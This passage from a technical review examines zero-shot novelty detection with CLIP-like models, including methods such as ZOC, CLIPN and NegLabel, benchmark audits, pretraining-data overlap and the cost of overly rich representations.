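The butterfly example shows how ten words can change the result so much. We can add the name "viceroy" to the three known names and assume that its cosine similarity is 0.33 with the viceroy photograph and 0.28 with the monarch photograph. At a temperature of 0.01, the three known names together receive 0.88 of the probability for the monarch photograph and 0.02 for the viceroy photograph. Without "viceroy", the highest probability would be above 0.99 for both photographs.

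By the earlier bound on AUROC, the second score of 0.947 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.67 between the features of known and novel images. CLIP's image vectors therefore already separated the two collections fairly well, and the detector that scored 0.695 left most of that separation unused.

The choice of extra names matters. When Fort and colleagues put "the opposite of" in front of each known name and used the results as the extra names, the AUROC was 0.614, lower than with no extra names. For house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997.

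Once someone has supplied the novel names, though, this is barely novelty detection, because the system is sorting images between two lists of names. It makes no difference which list is the known one. When Fort and colleagues swapped the known and novel collections, the AUROC with both sets of names was again 0.947. They suggest using the method when people know the outliers' names but have no pictures of them. A safeguard for unforeseen situations can't depend on knowing the names in advance, so later researchers looked for substitutes.

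### Generated labels

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, introduce ZOC, a method that generates candidate names for each image. ZOC attaches a caption generator to CLIP's image encoder. They trained the generator on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. For each test image, ZOC takes the 35 most likely words at every position in the caption and uses them all as extra names in a score like that of Fort and colleagues.

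ZOC can detect a novel image even when its candidate words don't include the correct name. In an example with six known classes, including airplanes and dogs, the test image shows a boat. The captioning model doesn't produce the word "boat", but its candidates still fit the image better than any known class name, so ZOC flags the image as novel.

Across five benchmarks made from CIFAR and TinyImageNet, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.873 for CLIP's maximum softmax probability over the known class names. On CIFAR-100, with 20 known classes and 80 novel ones, ZOC scored 0.821, slightly below the 0.835 of a specialised classifier that started from CLIP's weights and trained on labelled images of the known classes.

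ZOC sometimes misses near novelties. It tended to accept tractors as known because they resembled the known classes "school bus" and "go-kart", and koalas because they resembled "orangutan" and "German shepherd". It can also raise a false alarm when a generated word describes a known object too well. For one photograph of an espresso, which was a known class, the generated word "coffee" took so much of the probability that ZOC judged the drink novel.

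Captions are also a poor source of fine distinctions. Esmaeilpour and colleagues note that the right name may be missing when it is more specific than the captions in MS-COCO. Someone captioning a photo of a viceroy for MS-COCO would probably write "butterfly", which fits a monarch just as well.

### A learned "no"

A simpler prompt such as "no monarch" doesn't work, because CLIP handles negation poorly. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared dog pictures with texts for "dog" and "cat" and with negated versions of both. The similarities overlapped so much that CLIP could not distinguish a text about a dog from a text about the absence of one. This isn't surprising, since people rarely write captions about what a picture leaves out, and it may be why the "opposite of" names failed.

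CLIPN adds a second text encoder for the negated phrases. It starts as a copy of the original and trains on about three million captioned images while the image encoder stays frozen. Training teaches it that the negated caption of an image is false of that image and true of the other images in the batch. A second objective pushes each caption and its negation apart. CLIPN can then compute, for each known class j, a probability q_j that the image does *not* show it. Its probability that the image is novel is

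p_novel = 1 − Σ_j (1 − q_j) p_j

where p_j is the ordinary softmax probability for class j. For example, if CLIP gives "monarch" 0.9 and "ringlet" 0.1, and the negated encoder gives q values of 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 0.19 and p_novel is 0.81. The confident "monarch" counts for little because the other encoder disagrees with it.

With ImageNet as the known classes and the same four sets of far novelties, CLIPN accepted 31.1% of novel images, compared with 42.7% for MCM. Part of this gap may come from the underlying model, since Wang and colleagues used a public reproduction of CLIP with different training data and took MCM's figure from the earlier paper. They also compared scores on a single model for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.778 for the softmax score, 0.852 for the maximum logit and 0.881 for CLIPN. CLIPN's result is the closest of the three to the 0.947 that Fort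 and colleagues reached with the real names.

CLIPN's training may not prepare it well for new classes that are closely related to the known ones. Most pairs of images in a random batch are unrelated, so the second encoder can learn what "no" means from easy cases, such as a dog picture and a caption about a kitchen. It rarely has to learn that a picture of a viceroy butterfly shows no monarch butterfly.

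### Words from a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues take their extra names from WordNet, a database of English words. Their method, NegLabel, encodes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives and measures each word's distance to every known name. It then takes the fifth percentile of each word's distances, which is close to the smallest but is little affected by one odd name, and keeps the 10,000 words with the highest values. The score is again the share of probability that goes to the known names, but NegLabel computes it separately for several groups of words and averages the results. This limits the effect of a few words that happen to fit an image from a known class.

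Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why using so many words helps. An image "matches" a word if their similarity passes some cutoff. If a known image matches each of M words independently with probability p₁, and a novel image does so with a slightly higher probability p₂, the expected numbers of matches are Mp₁ and Mp₂. The gap between them grows in proportion to M, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √M. If p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.012, counting matches across 100 words gives an AUROC of about 0.55. With 10,000 words, the expected counts are 100 and 120 and the AUROC is about 0.91. In practice, matches are not independent, since an image that matches "lorry" will probably match "truck" too, so the true benefit is smaller.

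On ImageNet with the four far sets, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of novel images, the best result of these methods.

However, the model depends on p₂ being larger than p₁, which may not hold for near novelties. NegLabel drops words close to the known names. If "monarch" is a known name, it would probably leave out "viceroy", and there is no reason to expect a viceroy image to match "trombone" or "glacier" more often than a monarch image does. Keeping the close words would bring back ZOC's espresso problem. Later methods get their words from other sources but still prefer distant ones. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to object detectors, gets candidate names from a language model and keeps those least similar to the known ones.

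### Does detection still follow accuracy?

Vaze and colleagues found the correlation in 2021 in networks trained on images of the known classes. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) checked whether it also holds for CLIP. They tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers, using five sets of novel images.

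Among zero-shot models trained on data from the same source, higher ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with better novelty detection. Models trained on OpenAI's original collection of captioned images followed one trend line, and models trained on LAION, a public collection, followed another. At equal accuracy, the models trained on OpenAI's collection detected novelty better on three of the five test sets. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. The correlation was no longer clear after the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

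Ming and colleagues tested fine-tuning more directly. They froze the larger CLIP's image encoder and trained a new output layer on labelled ImageNet images, which raised accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. With the softmax score, the fine-tuned classifier accepted 53.7% of novelties, compared with 38.2% for MCM with class names. With the energy score, the same classifier accepted 29.4%. Whether detection improved along with accuracy therefore depended on the score.

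In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy and detection of unknown classes rise together for image-text models that label whole pictures, but not for those that locate objects within a picture. They also tried making the list of class names much longer to cover missing names, but this made the models worse at both recognising known classes and detecting unknown ones.

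An extra name helps only if it fits the novel images better than the known names do, and it does harm if it also fits the known images. NegLabel adds 10,000 words and still improves, but it chooses words that are unlikely to fit the known images. It also sums over all the known names, so a husky still gets a high score when CLIP can't tell it from a malamute, as long as both are on the list.

### An audit of seven detectors

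Most of the evidence for these methods came from CLIP with ImageNet as the known classes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, asked whether a detector that wins there is also a good choice elsewhere. They ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 different sets of known classes, including birds, food, satellite images, paintings and handwritten digits. The table gives the FPR95 for six of these sets, then each detector's mean and worst result. (Those two rows leave out a set of textures, because some of its supposedly novel images came from the same collection.)

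| Known classes | Softmax | Max logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 68% | 75% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 22% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Quick line drawings | 97% | 40% | 16% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
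| Handwritten digits | 35% | 24% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Mean | 63.7% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 52.4% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

The first column is the softmax score at CLIP's own temperature, which is much lower than the temperature used in MCM. GL-MCM also matches the class names with parts of the image. Mahalanobis distance needs unlabelled images of the known classes, and NegLabel needs its dictionary, so neither works from the known class names alone.

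Every detector did badly on at least one set. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case FPR95, at 89%. Mahalanobis distance had the best mean but was almost useless on ImageNet.

De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two newer image-text models, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core, using the five detectors that need neither the dictionary nor fitting to known images. They grouped the known classes into 13 tasks, and the best detector also depended on the model in seven of them.

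The individual figures need some care because the novel images for most of the 17 sets came from a shared pool, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images that might show a known class. They call these stress tests rather than strict measures of novelty. The older ImageNet tests have flaws too. For example, the same photograph of an igloo appears both in Places, where it counts as novel, and among ImageNet's known images.

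### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two quantities computed from the cosines. *Level* is the highest cosine, which measures how strongly the image matches the closest class name. *Sharpness* is the highest cosine minus the average cosine over all the names, which measures how much the closest name stands out.

MCM ignores level completely. If every cosine for an image rises by the same amount γ, each term in the softmax grows by the factor exp(γ/τ), which cancels. What remains is close to a measure of sharpness. When the temperature is large compared with the spread of the cosines, as it is at τ = 1,

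S_MCM ≈ 1/K + (max_i s_i − mean_i s_i) / (Kτ)

For the monarch in the earlier table, the highest cosine is 0.30 and the mean is 0.24, so the formula gives 1/3 + 0.06/3 = 0.353. The exact score is 0.354.

On ImageNet, it helps that the softmax ignores the overall level of the cosines. A known image usually fits one of the thousand names much better than the rest, while a novel image may fit many of them moderately well. When Ming and colleagues used the highest cosine without a softmax, the error rate on ImageNet rose from 42.7% to 69.1%. They also proved that the softmax cannot make detection worse under certain conditions, including that, for a novel image, the names other than the best match all have similar cosines.

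Birds are the opposite case. A photograph of a listed warbler probably matches dozens of other bird names almost as well, so no name stands out. Suppose its best cosine is 0.30 and its average is 0.27, while a picture of a street has a best of 0.15 and an average of 0.12. Sharpness is 0.03 for both, so MCM gives them the same score, although the level separates them easily. This fits the audit, where MCM accepted 23% of novel images on the bird task and the maximum logit accepted 2%.

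Satellite images look so little like captioned photographs that even those from known classes don't match any class name clearly. This leaves MCM with very little basis for separating known images from novel ones, so it accepted as known 98% of novel images that looked nothing like satellite pictures.

NegLabel depends on a third source of information, the dictionary. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. Whatever the known classes were, between 89.5% and 93% of the words it selected were the same as for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the dictionary covers the kinds of novelty that tend to appear in ImageNet tests much better than it covers other kinds.

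### Combining the signals

Their remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, wraps around an existing detector. It uses a thousand unlabelled images of the known classes to learn which values are normal for the detector's score, for level and for sharpness. (Level and sharpness here also take account of separate parts of the image.) For a new image, it converts each of the three into a percentile among the known images and keeps the lowest:

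G(x) = min{U_score(x), U_level(x), U_sharpness(x)}

If an image is at the 60th percentile for the detector's score and the 55th for sharpness, but the 2nd for level, its final score is 0.02, so one abnormal value is enough to reject an image. In one example, a picture of a texture passed on level and failed on sharpness, and a picture of a bus did the reverse.

De la Jara and colleagues tested the guard on five tasks, giving equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and digits. It lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%, and it improved every other detector they applied it to. The choice of detector also mattered less, because the gap between the best and worst of the five that use only class names fell from 29.9 points to 3.3. When they replaced level and sharpness with random noise, MCM got worse, so the gain doesn't come just from having more ways to reject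 an image.

The guard needs images of the known classes, which removes part of the appeal of zero-shot detection. In a wider test with nine versions of the three models, it also made detection worse in 55 of 135 cases, once by 16 points. A milder version never made detection worse by more than about one point, but it lowered the FPR95 by only 1.5 points on average.

None of this helps much with near novelties on ImageNet, which is also not visible in the averages. The next table shows MCM's FPR95 before and after adding the full guard, and includes iNaturalist as a set of far novelties.

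| Novel images | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 88.7% → 85.5% | 79.2% → 82.3% | 85.3% → 84.0% |
| NINCO | 79.9% → 72.0% | 65.8% → 70.3% | 71.0% → 69.0% |
| iNaturalist | 31.9% → 16.0% | 30.5% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 30.1% |

With CLIP, the guard halved the errors on far novelties but barely changed those on SSB-hard. As a rough comparison, the fine-tuned ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted 27.5% of NINCO's novelties in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

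De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't help when a novel image looks normal on all three measures, as an image of a viceroy does. The image matches "monarch" strongly, and much better than it matches the other names on the list.

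## Were the test classes new to the pretrained models?

The viceroy is not one of ImageNet's thousand standard classes, but it has its own category in ImageNet-21k. If a network is pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the thousand classes, a benchmark may count viceroys as novel because they are absent from those classes, even though the network learned from photographs labelled "viceroy" during pretraining.

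Fort and colleagues' DNA test contains classes that were new to the model as well. Biologists discovered its novel groups of bacteria after 2016, and the pretraining data included only groups discovered earlier.

Most benchmarks count a class as novel if it is not on the list of known classes. Ming and colleagues define novelty this way for CLIP. Miller and colleagues likewise define the problem for image-text models as recognising objects missing from the list of names. They argue that training on internet-scale data does not solve this problem, because the model must still choose from a finite list and often gives a listed name to an unlisted object.

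A good benchmark score therefore shows that a system can detect classes that aren't on its list, but is weaker evidence that it can detect things that did not appear in any form in the model's pretraining data.

### Overlap with the pretraining data

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues noted that the vision transformer in their comparison had benefited from pretraining on some of the supposedly unseen categories. For their fine-grained tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided this overlap by pretraining on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

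Overlap is harder to check in newer models. OpenAI keeps CLIP's 400 million captioned images private. DINOv3 learned from LVD-1689M, a collection of about 1.7 billion images. Collections this large very likely include donuts and fur seals.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this leakage could distort results in either direction. A model might assign a novel image to a known category, or a method like CLIPN, which learns what "no" means, might recognise the novel object. The survey recommends testing on specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite pictures. That would probably reduce the overlap, but it would also change the kind of image, so a lower score would not show that lack of exposure caused it.

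### Does overlap inflate the scores?

Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's 64 classes into 55 that belong to an ImageNet-21k category and only nine that do not. If the benefit of pretraining came mainly from having seen the test classes, it should shrink or disappear on those nine.

The table uses their results for the six pairs of networks compared earlier, with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Each number is how many percentage points lower FPR95 was with the broader pretraining.

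| Architecture | Softmax, 9 classes outside ImageNet-21k | Softmax, 55 classes inside | Mahalanobis, 9 classes outside | Mahalanobis, 55 classes inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| DeiT3-B | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
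| Mean | 8.1 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 14.4 |

With the softmax score, the average benefit was almost twice as large for classes inside ImageNet-21k, as expected if overlap inflates the scores. With Mahalanobis distance, the benefit was larger for classes outside ImageNet-21k in five of the six pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall and caution that the two groups of classes differ in size and difficulty.

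Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion. A class without its own category in ImageNet-21k may also have close relatives there, or appear unlabelled in some of the images. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining helps only because it includes the test classes.

Overlap can even make detection worse. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze networks pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes and trained a new output layer to recognise CIFAR-100. The novelties were new images from 30 of the ImageNet classes, excluding any classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100. A small vision transformer pretrained with labels had a softmax AUROC of 0.895. The same architecture pretrained without labels, using DINO, scored 0.566, although it was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100.

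Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two networks arrange classes from pretraining. Pretraining with labels gathers each class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the new output layer assigns to known classes. Without labels, images of the same class are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. Detectors that ignore the new output layer and measure distances directly in the pretrained features could find these novelties with either kind of pretraining.

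The two networks scored 0.757 and 0.733 when the novel images came from CIFAR-10. Miyai and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 as outside the pretraining data because its pictures are small and blurry, but ImageNet also has many dogs and trucks. The large gap between the networks on the same ImageNet pictures is better evidence than comparing the two sets of pictures.

### What a few labelled examples are worth

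Fort and colleagues measured how much detection improved with more direct exposure to the novel classes. They trained a simple classifier on the features of a fine-tuned vision transformer, with one output for each of the hundred known CIFAR-100 classes and ten novel CIFAR-10 classes. They used all the known training images but only a few novel ones, repeating the novel images to keep the classes roughly balanced. The detection score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the known classes.

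| Labelled images per novel class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.997 |

One image per class, ten in all, closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. On the DNA test, ten labelled sequences from each novel group raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86.

These gains don't show how much a detector benefits from overlap in pretraining. The vision transformer had already trained on ImageNet-21k, which has categories for airplanes and trucks, before it received the extra images. But pretraining can teach a network to recognise these objects without training the detector to reject them. The extra images added the information that airplanes and trucks are not among the known classes, along with examples of how they look in CIFAR-10.

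The experiment is closer to a detector that learns from labeled examples of unfamiliar objects it has caught. If an engineer labels the first few, the detector should catch similar objects more reliably afterwards, but it still has to catch the first one without that help.

### Known objects in "novel" images

Like SSB-hard, some other ImageNet test sets contain many supposedly novel images that show known objects, which makes detectors look worse than they are. In similar samples, Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from the wildlife collection Species, and 53.4% from the easy set of Vaze and colleagues, but in only 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants.

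For example, "hayfield" in Places overlaps with the known class "hay". If a detector recognised the known objects as reliably as ordinary ImageNet images, it would accept 95% of them. On Places, it would then appear to miss 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, of the novelties, even if it missed no real ones.

This fault penalises better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer correctly recognised oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted that as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the benchmark counted it as a successful detection.

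For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues would not count a Sumatran orangutan as novel, because ImageNet's orangutan class includes the plain word "orangutan" as well as a scientific name that refers only to the Bornean species. They also removed pictures that showed only an animal's tracks or remains.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such cleaning on EVA02-L, a recent classifier with broad pretraining. With the best of 21 detectors for each test set, FPR95 was 30.0% on the full easy set of Vaze and colleagues and 33.1% on their full hard set, so near novelties looked barely harder to detect than distant ones. On small cleaned samples, FPR95 was 7.3% for the easy set and 24.0% for the hard set.

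A benchmark can also mislabel a whole class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a case in which a class counted as novel had been used both to train the model and to fit the detector. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar and so got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. When the researchers retrained without that class, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Hard novelties that the models already know

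Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set from images that were mislabelled in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, using a reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar known classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They kept the 655 images that showed no known object and whose contents they could name. These images cover 522 concepts. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

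The novel images in Fi-ImageNet-1k came through the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. They are also very hard to detect. EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them as known, compared with 16.9% of NINCO's novel images. A ResNet-50 trained only on the thousand known classes accepted 80.2% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images and 59.4% of NINCO's. EVA02-L's advantage was therefore about 43 percentage points on NINCO and only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

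The difficulty does not seem to come from the objects being new to the models. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image-text models using NegLabel's score, which compares an image with the names of the known classes and with extra names. The average FPR95 was 74.6% when the extra names were words from WordNet, and 58.6% when they were 20 similar categories per known class, suggested by a language model. When the extra names were the correct names of the novel objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model's FPR95 was 6.0%.

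Like Fort and colleagues' experiment with class names, this test is no longer novelty detection, because the models were given the correct names. But they could match most of these pictures to those names, so they had probably learned about the objects in pretraining. They still accepted most of the images as known when they had only the usual list, so familiarity from pretraining does not guarantee that a detector will flag a novelty.

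The test set overrepresents confusing cases, because ImageNet's labellers had already mislabelled every image in it. The training images may contain the same mistakes, in which case some networks have learned to classify Denison barbs as electric rays. The test set's annotators also kept only objects they could name, which excluded the ones most likely to be new to a model.

### Attempts to control the overlap

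The benchmark in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) also removes differences in style, by splitting the classes within each collection into known and novel halves. The collections cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. Without fine-tuning, the best network pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes averaged an AUROC of 0.730, while DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, averaged 0.798.

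The benchmark's hundred classes of everyday objects were chosen to overlap as little as possible with ImageNet's thousand. In the hardest tests, the known examples and the test images also came in different styles, such as photographs and clip art. The best ImageNet network scored 0.617, DINOv2 scored 0.722, and CLIP, using class names, scored 0.817. The classes were fairly new to the ImageNet networks, but not necessarily to DINOv2 or CLIP. The larger models might have done better because their features were more general or because they had seen the objects in training, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

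Another approach is to test what a model recognises before calling anything novel. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected images for 560 concepts, including fictional ones and ones affected by change over time. They count a concept as recognised if the image matches its name more closely than unrelated images usually match any name on the list. On the harder part of the collection, the average recognition rate rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those released in 2025, although it fell from 2022 to 2023.

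This measures recognition, not detection, but a benchmark could use it to choose novelties that a particular model does not recognise. The measure would need refining first. Luo and colleagues chose the harder images partly because an older CLIP model gave them low scores for matching their names, and this method could also select pictures that a web search had returned by mistake.

### Does the overlap matter in use?

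One reading is that overlap invalidates the gains from pretraining. The benchmarks are supposed to represent unforeseen situations, and a network trained on thousands of labelled fur seals has had preparation that it wouldn't have for a situation nobody foresaw.

The other reading is that deployment resembles the benchmarks, in that objects new to the classifier may be in the pretraining data. An engineer who builds a butterfly classifier may leave out the viceroy, but the pretraining data probably included pictures of it. Most lists of road hazards omit mattresses, but a mattress is an ordinary object. Miyai and colleagues add that an application on the web will receive pictures from the web, which is also where much of the pretraining data came from.

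Which reading is right depends on what goes wrong in practice. Let q be the share of surprises that are new to the model, and let m_new and m_seen be the rates at which the detector misses those surprises and the rest. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × m_seen + q × m_new

Suppose a detector misses 30% of the novelties that were in its network's pretraining data and 80% of those that weren't, and 5% of the novelties it encounters are of the second kind. Its overall miss rate is 32.5%, so a benchmark made entirely of classes from the pretraining data would give a good estimate, 30%. But it wouldn't reveal the 80% miss rate, which could matter more if unprecedented situations are the most dangerous.

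For everyday omissions from a list, the second reading seems right to me. The available evidence doesn't fully support the first reading, since pretraining helped with NINCO's nine classes outside ImageNet-21k and with bacteria absent from the pretraining data, although the architecture also changed in the DNA test. We can't reliably estimate m_new for large modern models from these results.

### An experiment to separate the readings

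The most direct test would remove classes from pretraining. Researchers could choose some known classes and a set of similar novel ones, then train four networks with the same architecture and recipe:

- one on the known classes alone;
- one with broad pretraining that excludes the novel classes and their close relatives;
- one that excludes only the novel classes;
- one with nothing excluded.

The three pretraining collections should have the same number of images and categories, with unrelated material replacing anything removed. The researchers would then train all four networks on the known classes and give them the same test. The difference between the last two networks would measure how much it helps to have seen the novel classes in pretraining. Adding back the related classes would show how much of the gain comes from learning similar distinctions, and the rest would come from breadth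 alone.

Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra classes is a small version of part of this design. Neither of their networks had trained on the novel classes, but the one trained on more classes still did much better. At a larger scale, researchers would have to search the images as well as delete labels, because a viceroy can appear in a picture captioned "butterfly".

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model several times. A cheaper test would use objects that first appeared on a known date, such as new car models. Take two pretrained networks, one trained before a car's release and one after, and measure how much better the later network detects it as novel. Then subtract the later network's improvement on similar but older cars, which both networks could have seen:

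value of exposure ≈ (later − earlier, new cars) − (later − earlier, old cars)

The subtraction removes the effect of general progress between the two networks, provided that progress helps equally with old and new cars. Newly described species would be less suitable, because people may have uploaded photos of them for years before a biologist named them.

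## Can a representation be too rich for novelty detection?

Broader pretraining gives a network more features that could reveal a novelty, but also more that vary for unimportant reasons, such as the lighting or the angle of a butterfly's wings. Without guidance about which features matter, a detector has to use them all.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, argue that making a representation richer must eventually make detection worse. They imagine an explorer ranking the stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another the hardest, and another the softest. The more properties the explorer considers, the less any single one makes a stone stand out.

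Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, gives a similar example with birds. Suppose the known birds vary in species, pose and background, and the novel ones have very long beaks. The representation has to include beak length, but nobody knows beforehand that beaks will matter, so it has to include many other attributes too. Ordinary variation in those attributes can hide the difference in beaks.

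### How irrelevant features hide a novelty

Reiss and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple model. Each input has d independent features, which follow a standard normal distribution among known inputs. Novel inputs follow the same distribution, except that the mean of one feature is shifted by Δ. The detector computes how probable an input is under the known distribution, which is equivalent to measuring its squared distance from the mean. At a fixed false alarm rate, the share of novelties caught falls towards that rate as d grows, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

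To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there are k features and the shift is 3 standard deviations. The squared distance has mean k and variance 2k for known inputs, and mean k + 9 and variance 2k + 36 for novel ones. Treating both as normal gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4k + 36))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Features | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | about 50% |
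| 100 | 0.67 | about 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | about 92% |

The shifted feature is equally informative in all three rows, so a detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97 for any k. The representation here contains the necessary information, unlike that of a network that never learned the viceroy's line, but the score dilutes it. Mahalanobis distance would not help, since every feature in the example has the same variance.

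Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in a small medical dataset with eight measurements per patient, including glucose, insulin and age. They treated healthy patients as the known cases and patients with diabetes as the anomalies. The detector measured each patient's distance to the nearest healthy patients. Its AUROC rose as they added the four most relevant measurements, then fell as they added the other four. But ranking the measurements by relevance takes some knowledge of diabetes, and such knowledge wouldn't be available for an unforeseen condition.

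### Cars, faces and beards

Their larger experiments used pictures of cars and faces that vary in several ways at once. In one set of tests, they chose an attribute, such as facial expression, and treated one of its values as novel and the rest as known. The basic detector measured each test image's distance to the nearest known images, using features from a small ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

They compared this with two fine-tuned networks. One was trained on labels for the attribute that distinguished the novel images, although these labels included only the known values. The other was trained on labels for a different attribute. They also trained a linear classifier on the original features using labelled novel images, much like Garrepalli's oracle. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the nine attributes.

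| Attribute that makes an image novel | No guidance | Labels for that attribute | Labels for another attribute | Linear classifier with labelled novelties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: camera elevation | 0.585 | 0.691 | 0.556 | 0.886 |
| Car: rotation | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.703 | 0.980 |
| Car: model | 0.879 | 0.968 | 0.671 | 0.999 |
| Face: person | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.728 | 0.999 |
| Face: expression | 0.547 | 0.708 | 0.553 | 0.822 |
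| Celebrity: hair colour | 0.501 | 0.586 | 0.542 | 0.845 |
| Celebrity: beard style | 0.610 | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.915 |

Without guidance, the detector picked out new people well but did barely better than chance on new expressions. The linear classifier shows that the same features did contain information about expression. Reiss and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that the representation is too expressive.

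That conclusion is too strong. Labelled novelties would improve detection with almost any representation, and distance to the nearest images doesn't account for how much each feature normally varies. These experiments also didn't enlarge a representation step by step, as the diabetes experiment did. They show that irrelevant variation can hide a novelty, but they don't show that a larger network would be worse at finding it.

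The results support the claim that guidance matters. Labels for the right attribute helped in every row, while labels for the wrong one could hurt. For example, a network trained to recognise the angle of a head became much worse at noticing a new person. For hair colour and beards, though, even the wrong labels were better than none.

### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Most detectors measure whether a classifier is uncertain or whether an input's features are unusual. Li and colleagues make the more general criticism that neither measurement shows whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that better scores won't fix this.

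A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier is unsure which label to give even though the image is familiar. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known images, the AUROC against a set of novel ImageNet categories fell to about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, and an ImageNet classifier was as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about its known classes.

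Some methods instead try to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the network trains on more examples of the known classes. Training on a million more pictures of trucks would reduce it, but dogs would still be just as novel.

Distance-based detection fails when known and novel features overlap, as they did for cats and dogs in the three-class example, or when irrelevant features dominate. To measure the effect of irrelevant features, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and found the main directions in which the features of known and novel images varied. They kept between 32 and 256 of these directions, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and a linear oracle.

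No real detector could make that selection, because it requires the novel images. On a small vision transformer, selecting the 32 directions that helped most with novel ImageNet categories also made textures and iNaturalist species harder to detect. This is stronger evidence for the trade-off than the car and face experiments, because only the choice of features changes, not the network or the type of score.

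Modelling the known data more accurately doesn't necessarily help. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is novel are proportional to

p(x | novel) / p(x | known)

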